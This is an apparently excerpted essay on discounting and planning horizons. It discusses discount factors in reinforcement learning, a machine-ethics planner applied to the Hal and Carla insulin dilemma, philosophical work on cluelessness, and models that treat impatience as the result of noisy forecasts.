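### Discount factors as training settings

Textbooks usually present the discount factor as part of a machine's objective, and *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* says so explicitly. But *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports that when machines learn complicated tasks with neural networks, a lower discount factor generally makes their performance much more stable, even if the objective includes no discounting. An engineer who sets the factor at 0.99 may therefore be adjusting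 the learning process without taking a view on whether later rewards are worth less.

Fedus and colleagues studied both uses in 2019. In their version of a dangerous environment, the hazard is set at random at the start of each episode, and the agent doesn't observe it. Uncertainty about a constant hazard leads to hyperbolic weights, but standard learning methods rely on exponential ones. To build an agent that could use hyperbolic weights, they trained a single network to learn many estimates of the same future at once, each with its own discount factor, and then combined the estimates.

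Suppose an agent uses two discount factors, 0.99 and 0.8, to choose between a path that gives a reward of 10 at step 5 and another that gives 30 at step 30. At 0.99 the paths are worth 9.5 and 22.2, and at 0.8 they are worth 3.3 and almost nothing. If the agent gives the two estimates equal weight, the paths score 6.4 and 11.1, and it takes the longer one. With more factors and suitable weights, the averaged discount curve comes close to a hyperbola. Fedus and colleagues showed the method working in Pathworld, a small test environment where longer paths offer more reward at greater risk.

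They then tested it on Atari video games and reported the surprising result that an agent that learned about several horizons at once often outperformed Rainbow, a strong game-playing agent of the time, whether or not it used hyperbolic weights to act. The extra horizons seem to have served as practice, since an agent that must predict its score over both ten steps and a thousand presumably learns more about the game. The improvement therefore doesn't seem to reflect any attitude to the future.

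More recently, Samiei and colleagues tested which discount factors work best in small grid worlds, judging agents by their total undiscounted reward. In one task, an agent had to gather 40 items from two clusters. The best discount factor was about 0.94 (16 steps by their measure) when the clusters were tight, and about 0.97 (32 steps) when the items were more scattered. In a task with a distant goal worth 40 points, horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked best, and an undiscounted learner was not among the top performers. In a third task, where a large prize disappeared after a time limit, the best horizon was 128 steps.

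These are fairly clear cases of as-if discounting. The aim gives every step equal weight, but the agent that best achieves it discounts by 3 or 6 percent a step, and the best rate changes with the layout of the grid. If the rate expressed how much later items matter, there would be no reason for it to change when someone moves the items further apart.

Samiei and colleagues also built an agent that learns with ten discount factors and adjusts how much it relies on each, in order to estimate the undiscounted total. As it moved through the three tasks in sequence, it earned between 36 and 40 points in every run, close to the score of the best single factor for each task. It always learned to reach the prize that disappears, but it collected the last few points less reliably. In five runs of the third task, it relied mostly on factors that do worse on their own. The method is promising but unproven,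 since it was tested in only ten runs and in simple worlds.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, find support for the idea that a shorter planning horizon can also help an agent, especially when it sees only part of its environment. Ignoring later rewards introduces a systematic error, but predicting them from poor information adds noise, which may be worse.

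It is therefore risky to infer a machine's values from its discount factor, and just as risky to assume that a training setting can do no moral harm. Engineers may choose a factor of 0.97 because it works well in training. If the finished machine then makes decisions that affect people a thousand steps later, it gives those effects a weight of about 6 in 100 trillion (0.97^1000), although nobody decided that those people should count for so little.

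### A moral planner that stops when the insulin arrives

Designers of machines that make ethical decisions also have to choose a horizon. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can follow several moral theories at once, such as a utilitarian theory that adds up harms and a rule that forbids stealing. The planner considers sequences of actions up to a finite horizon H. It doesn't discount, but it gives every state at H a null worth, so nothing after H affects its choice.

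The test case is an old dilemma about a diabetic called Hal, who has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. In the simple version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each hour that he waits, so he has a 16 percent chance of surviving. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60 percent chance that both live, a 15 percent chance that only Hal dies, a 15 percent chance that only Carla dies and a 10 percent chance that both die. With each death scored at −10, the expected score is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting, so stealing is the better choice under the utilitarian theory.

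Kolker and colleagues then ran a longer version with a delivery in 200 minutes and a decision every ten. Hal might be caught on the way, and he could leave money for Carla. The planner counts a possible outcome against a policy if, in hindsight, another choice would have been better and Hal could have foreseen this. When Hal's and Carla's interests ranked equally, the planner chose theft, with a regret score of 0.109. Adding a rule against theft raised the score to 0.237 but didn't change the decision. When the rule allowed theft with compensation, Hal left the larger sum and the score was 0.147. When Carla's life came first, Hal had to wait at home.

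Kolker and colleagues treat the task as ending at the delivery, which they describe as the time when the dilemma no longer applies. This seems reasonable, but only the immediate danger to Hal ends then. Being arrested matters in their model because it keeps Hal from the insulin, but the model leaves out a trial a month later, any lasting injury to Hal or Carla, and whether Carla ever trusts her neighbour again.

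The most important thing the planner leaves out is whether Hal replaces the insulin he took from Carla. Kolker and colleagues assume that he does so once his delivery arrives. Without insulin, Carla has a 10 percent chance of dying in every ten-minute step. If Hal couldn't replace it, she would have a 47 percent chance of dying within the following hour, and the planner would score that danger at zero.

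Deaths before H are a partial exception. The score of −10 for a death presumably reflects the years the person loses, nearly all of which fall after the 200 minutes. The scoring therefore includes long-term losses when somebody dies before H, but not when somebody is merely worse off at H. A substitute drug that kept Hal alive until the delivery and killed him the next morning would score as well as insulin.

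Estimating the value of each state at H would fix much of this. In the two-hour version, stealing leads by 3.4 points, about a third of a death. If its later consequences were worse than those of waiting by more than that, the utilitarian theory would favour waiting. They may well not be that much worse, since Hal's life is at stake, but the planner can't compare them while it assigns every final state the same value. The planner already uses rough estimates of unexplored states to guide its search, so it wouldn't need a new kind of mechanism.

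Longer horizons would take a lot of computation. Even with two people and 200 minutes, the planner's problem has 286 combinations of situation and time, and the planner had to examine 243 of them in the main runs. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, and Kolker and colleagues recommend their method only for small problems. They suggest that looking a fixed number of steps ahead would help.

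Kolker and colleagues adapted the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of looking back from possible outcomes, but his standard was more demanding. As they describe it, he wanted people to consider a decision up to the point where all its major foreseeable outcomes have ended. Hal can foresee a trial and an empty shelf in Carla's fridge, so by that standard the delivery is too early a horizon.

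## Patient agents who cannot see far, 2000 to 2026

If Hal breaks into Carla's house, he can foresee being put on trial, but not that the noise will wake a neighbour, who will oversleep, catch a later train, meet somebody on it and have a child who would otherwise never have existed. Almost every choice has effects like these, and nobody can calculate them. A planner might stop at year 20 because it has no idea how its options will compare after that.

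### Effects that nobody can foresee

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that comparing two acts properly means comparing their effects over an infinite future. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) observed that nobody plans by forecasts more than a few centuries ahead, and that people usually think they have acted rationally if they have secured a balance of good within years, months or even days. They assume that later effects won't generally reverse that balance. Moore called this a "large postulate" and insisted that ignorance of the far future doesn't justify it.

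He suggested that the effects of an act might fade, because later events depend more and more on circumstances that would have been the same anyway. On this view, most choices may make no great difference after a century. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart later compared this to ripples on a pond. If they were right, a long enough horizon would leave out very little.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves (2016) argues that the effects of an action don't fade. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and they delay others in turn. Sooner or later this changes when some couple conceives, and so which child they have. Everything that child does is partly a result of the help, and the number of people affected grows with each generation.

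The effects also do not cancel out in fact. Suppose an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of welfare. The total will typically be about 80 units from zero, and with a million effects, about 800. The unforeseen effects of something as small as helping a person across a road will almost certainly outweigh the intended one.

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used such cases against consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets out the argument. The foreseeable consequences of most important acts are a tiny fraction of their actual consequences. If actual consequences decide what is right, then nobody can tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since it changed who was born afterwards.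 But people can tell that he did, so consequentialism must be false.

Greaves replies that a planner should compare expected consequences. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so might walking past her. Every such story about helping has an equally plausible counterpart about walking past, so the planner should give the two stories the same probability. The expected difference from these effects is then exactly zero, however large the actual difference turns out to be.

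Lenman had already objected that this reply relies on the principle of indifference, which requires equal probabilities for possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Someone who knows nothing about a book's colour would give red a probability of a half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much less if each colour is listed separately. Greaves grants that nobody has worked out the right restrictions. But rejecting the principle altogether would also undermine medical trials, which need some neutral starting point, and the principle seems to apply as clearly to the case of the old lady as to a coin about which we know nothing.

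### What a cutoff requires

The expected advantage of one option over another has two parts:

expected advantage = expected difference up to T + expected difference after T

A hard cutoff keeps the first part and drops the second. It is guaranteed to rank the options correctly only if the second part is zero. If the second part is small but not zero, the cutoff can still rank them wrongly when they are tied or nearly tied up to T, as the two water pipes were.

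The second part can be zero even if billions of people will be alive after T, but a small change in the odds can make it matter. Suppose one option saves ten more lives by year 20 and also sets off later events that will either save or end a thousand lives. If both outcomes are equally likely, the later events add nothing to the option's expected value. If the odds are 50.5 to 49.5 in favour of the bad outcome, the expected loss is ten lives, which cancels the whole advantage.

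Symmetric ignorance is also not tied to any particular date. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable if there is clear reason to think it more likely under one option than another, even if it is very unlikely under both. A leak from a steel drum in year 500 is foreseeable in this sense, but the train that Hal's neighbour catches tomorrow is not. This reasoning supports ignoring effects on which the evidence is symmetric, whether they occur tomorrow or in a thousand years. A cutoff approximates this rule only if the evidence about all kinds of effects becomes symmetric at roughly the same date.

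### When the evidence conflicts

An agent often has some reasons to think that one option will tend to have better long-run effects, other reasons to think that the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness.

Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which charity evaluators rank highly because the bednets it distributes prevent the deaths of young children. Preventing those deaths also affects the size of the population for decades, partly because the children may have children themselves and partly because parents may change how many they have. These population effects may be larger than the benefit to the children. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, and because these arguments are not symmetrical, a planner need not treat them as equally likely to be right.

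Suppose some nets directly produce 10 units of welfare. On one reasonable forecast their later effects add 200 units, and on another they subtract 150, so the total is either 210 or −140. A planner with a hard cutoff ignores the later effects and scores the nets at 10, which matches neither forecast. Even if the planner weighted the forecasts equally, the later effects would average 25, not zero.

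Greaves considers several rules for a planner who declines to settle on any single probability for the two forecasts. A liberal rule permits an option unless another does better on every reasonable forecast, so the planner may either buy the nets or not. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other does better on any reasonable forecast, which rules out both. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2020) combines the liberal rule with deep uncertainty about indirect effects. It concludes that no compelling theory of choice takes both the long run and the depth of our uncertainty seriously while supporting the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with given resources. Whichever rule is right, a cutoff at year 20 would give the planner a definite answer only by leaving out the evidence that makes the choice hard.

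*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, a discussion note, argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. The line between the two kinds of case could certainly shift as a planner thinks harder. For example, the planner might notice that people who receive help tend to help others, and the case of the old lady would then no longer be perfectly symmetric.

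### A patient planner with noisy forecasts

Most planners are in between. They have some evidence about later effects, and it gets worse with distance. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, worked out how a perfectly patient agent should use such evidence. Their agent values welfare equally at every date, but it has to imagine what each option will be worth, and it imagines distant events less accurately. The model has four steps:

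1. The true values, u, of options of a certain kind vary around an average m, with variance V. The agent knows m and V, which make up its prior, meaning what it believes before it looks at a particular option.
2. For an option that pays off in t years, the agent forms an estimate s, which equals u plus a random error. The error is zero on average, and its variance is N × t, so it grows in proportion to the delay.
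3. The agent combines the estimate with the prior average and gives each a weight of 1 divided by its variance, so the less reliable figure counts for less.
4. With a standing for N/V, the agent's best guess is therefore

best guess = m + (s − m)/(1 + at)

The errors average out to zero, so the average guess about an option with true value u is m + (u − m)/(1 + at). If m is zero, this is u/(1 + at), the hyperbolic discount function with a in place of k.

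Suppose life-saving schemes vary around an average of zero with a standard deviation of 50 lives, so V is 2,500. If the variance of the forecast error grows by 250 a year, a is 0.1. The typical error is then about 35 lives for a scheme that pays off in year 5 and 87 lives for one that pays off in year 30. On average, the planner will count ten lives in year 5 as 6.7 and a hundred lives in year 30 as 25. The hyperbolic planner gave the same scores, and so did the planner facing an unknown hazard rate, who was unsure whether anyone would be alive. In this case the planner is unsure how much good the scheme will do.

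The weight never reaches zero. This model would produce a hard cutoff at year 20 only if the planner's forecasts were perfect for twenty years and worthless from year 21. Exponential weights also require an odd pattern of forecast errors. With a discount factor of 0.95, the error variance would have to be 3.7 times V by year 30 and 168 times V by year 100, compared with 3 and 10 times V for the hyperbola. Gabaix and Laibson call the assumptions behind the exponential version heroic.

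### Why the prior average matters

When a forecast is poor, the agent's guess moves towards m, and m need not be zero. In one of Gabaix and Laibson's examples, m is 1 and a is 0.1. The typical guesses about three events are these:

| True value | If it happens now | In 10 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The first event looks less valuable the further away it is, as it would to an agent who discounts the future. The second looks more valuable with distance. The third is harmful, but it seems neutral from ten years away and good from thirty.

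This helps to explain why a cutoff is harmless when the options have the same average distant effects, as in Greaves's symmetric cases. For very distant effects, the planner's estimate for any option is close to the average for options of that kind. If those averages differ, the expected difference between the options remains however far ahead the planner looks. A planner may be unable to predict what a particular vaccine programme will have achieved in a hundred years, yet know that such programmes have tended to do more lasting good than new car parks. Being unable to predict the particular programme's effects doesn't justify treating the two as equal after year 20.

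Moving an estimate towards the average can also hide a danger. In another of their examples, a driver sees a distant pothole and can steer around it at a cost of 2. Hitting it will cost 4, but the average pothole costs only 1, and the variance of the error in the driver's estimate is nine times the variance in cost among real potholes. The driver's typical guess is therefore 1.3, which is less than the cost of steering, so the driver hits the pothole. This mistake is no evidence that the driver doesn't care about the next few seconds.

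A planner might misjudge a rare disaster in the same way, because most options don't lead to one. The model also assumes that true values follow a bell curve, which makes extreme values almost impossible. If disasters are more common than a bell curve implies, the formula gives too little weight to an alarming forecast.

The patient planner can also change its mind, as the hyperbolic discounter did when choosing between saving 10 lives in year 5 and 30 in year 30. It favours the later scheme at first, but by year 5 it can see the nearer one clearly and usually switches. A hyperbolic discounter who foresaw such a switch would have a reason to commit to its first choice in advance, but Gabaix and Laibson's agent has no such reason, because it expects to be better informed later. Switching here saves twenty fewer lives, but only somebody who already knew the true numbers could have predicted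 the switch.

An observer may not be able to tell from choices alone whether an agent discounts the future or is patient but cannot see far ahead. Gabaix and Laibson prove that an observer who assumed their patient agent was an ordinary discounter would estimate its discount function as 1/(1 + at). To distinguish the two, the observer has to change what the agent knows or understands. Blanchard and Hayden did roughly this with monkeys in 2015. The monkeys discounted at about 10 percent a second when choosing between abstract rewards on a screen, but hardly at all when a similar choice resembled foraging.

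Gabaix and Laibson conclude that this kind of discounting has no normative significance, because it would disappear if the agent were fully informed. Their agent passes the certain-knowledge test because it gives year 21 full weight when its forecast has no error.

### Testing the model on people

Gershman and Bhui (2020), in *Rationally inattentive intertemporal choice*, tested an extended version of the model, building on a 2017 draft. In their version, people can forecast more accurately by thinking harder, and they think harder when more is at stake. Larger rewards should therefore make people more patient, as psychologists had long observed, and their choices less random.

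Each of 221 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, made 240 hypothetical choices between $1 now and a larger sum one to six months later. The larger sums averaged about $5 in both groups, but their variance was about 1 in one group and 5 in the other. Under the theory, the wider spread should weaken the link between larger rewards and less random choices, but not the link between larger rewards and patience.

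Both predictions held. The link with randomness was weaker in the group with the wider spread, though the result was only modestly significant (t = 2.22, p < 0.05). The link with patience did not differ detectably between the groups (p = 0.84). But a more flexible hyperbolic formula fitted the choices best, ahead of the paper's own model. The estimated probability that this formula was the most common pattern among the models compared was 0.61.

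Their own model did much better on older data from 1,284 Mexican students who each made 27 choices, where the corresponding probability was above 0.99. They also reanalysed a study in which 1,382 people said how much money in a month would be worth as much to them as a given sum now. Those who had to justify their answer in two or three sentences were more patient, especially when the sums were small. This fits the idea that people already think carefully about large sums.

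The new experiment seems to count against the simpler model, in which the amount of error is fixed. In that model, a is N/V, so making the variance of rewards five times larger should reduce a to a fifth and make people much more patient. In the best-fitting formula, patience depends only on the size of the reward, and that relationship was the same in both groups. This conclusion assumes that participants noticed how widely the rewards varied, and they may not have.

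Gershman and Bhui don't claim that poor foresight explains all discounting. They did not measure forecast errors directly, and the money was hypothetical. Their model also implies that people should mind a distant loss less than an immediate one, yet people often dread losses and want to get them over with. The results are reasonable evidence that people discount partly because they can't picture the future well, but they don't show how much impatience would remain if people could.

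### Discounting as a method

The main argument for putting a discount in the decision procedure but not in the criterion is that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they extend. A usable procedure has to rely on evidence, and evidence about the distant future is poor. A Roman engineer choosing between two routes for an aqueduct had no way to tell which would be better for people in 2026. On this view, the engineer was right to leave them out of the decision, although their welfare matters as much as any Roman's.

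The argument is sound for the engineer, whose evidence about 2026 was symmetric, but it less clearly supports a general discount rate. Greater uncertainty does not by itself lower an expected value. If a planner's best guess is that a scheme will save a hundred lives, it should count a hundred, whether the true figure probably lies between 90 and 110 or between 0 and 200. In Gabaix and Laibson's model, the weight corrects a raw estimate that the agent has not yet compared with its prior. A planner who has already made that correction and then discounts for uncertainty corrects for the same uncertainty twice. When the later scheme would save 30 lives, correcting once gives typical scores of 7.5 for the later scheme and 6.7 for the earlier one. Correcting twice gives 1.9 and 4.4, so the planner wrongly picks the earlier scheme.

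Lenman had a different objection. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare handout, he argued that consequentialists can justify a procedure only by showing that it actually produces the best results, which they can't do because they don't know its results over all time. The handout suggests two replies. People may be largely but not entirely clueless, so they can still see that some procedures are better than others. Or consequentialists could make expected rather than actual consequences the criterion itself. The Roman engineer who ignored 2026 would then have fully met the standard, not just followed a sensible shortcut.

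Thorstad and Mogensen (2020), in *Heuristics for clueless agents*, try to address cluelessness by distinguishing procedural from substantive rationality, roughly deliberating well from choosing the best option. Someone might deliberate well by using a simple rule that ignores the far future, even though the far future matters most to how good the choice is. An Effective Altruism Forum post with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that we have to settle what matters before we ask whether we can reliably track it. A lack of forecasts for year 21 therefore can't show that year 21 has no value.

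A cutoff in the procedure, adopted for lack of evidence, can also prolong that lack. A planner that scores everything after year 20 at zero has no reason to pay for a forecast of year 30, because the forecast could not change its scores. But if it leaves those years out only because it lacks evidence about them, it should be willing to pay for better evidence.

### Exponential discounting from temporal neutrality

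Poor forecasts can produce weights of many shapes. A philosophy paper, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, starts instead from the idea that timing shouldn't matter in itself, and derives the exponential shape. This sounds paradoxical, because neutrality between times usually means not discounting at all. The paper divides neutrality into two premises about a planner who is indifferent between one outcome on one date and another outcome on a second date:

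1. Consistency: the planner remains indifferent between the same outcomes on the same dates as time passes. This expresses the idea that it shouldn't matter whether an event is past, present or future.
2. Invariance: the planner is still indifferent if the date of the choice and the dates of both outcomes all move by the same amount. This expresses the idea that the calendar date shouldn't matter.

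Together, Invariance and Consistency imply a version of stationarity, the condition that Koopmans used for endless programmes. If a planner is indifferent between two outcomes, it remains indifferent when both move by the same amount of time and the date of the choice is unchanged. Suppose that in year 0 a planner is indifferent between saving 10 lives in year 5 and 36 in year 30. By Invariance, in year 3 it would be indifferent between saving 10 in year 8 and 36 in year 33. By Consistency, it must already be indifferent between those two in year 0, so only the 25-year gap matters. Stationarity and the usual axioms of expected utility then yield exponential weights.

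Each kind of hard cutoff violates one premise. In year 0, a planner with a rolling twenty-year cutoff is indifferent between saving 10 people in year 25 and 100 in year 30, but by year 10 it prefers to save the 100, which violates Consistency. A planner with a fixed cutoff at year 20 would rather save 100 people in year 15 than 10 in year 10. If the choice and both outcomes come ten years later, the 100 fall outside the cutoff, so it prefers to save the 10, which violates Invariance.

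The derivation doesn't determine the discount rate, which could be 5 percent, zero or even negative. Both premises allow the time between two outcomes to affect the choice. The paper also considers a stricter premise, that dates make no difference at all, which does imply a rate of zero. Under that premise, someone who prefers a red car to a blue one would have to prefer it even if the blue car came today and the red one in a hundred years.

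The paper acknowledges that both of its original premises can be disputed. People's preferences can change for good reasons, so perhaps they need not honour what they wanted years ago. Calendar dates also often matter, as when champagne is worth more on a birthday. A defender of Invariance can treat birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne, but it is hard to separate caring about the date from caring about what happens on it.

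Consistency also applies only if the planner learns nothing relevant in the meantime. Gabaix and Laibson's agent may lean towards saving 30 lives in year 30 and then, in year 5, save 10 instead. It valued every date equally throughout, and made choices that look inconsistent because it could see the nearer scheme more clearly.
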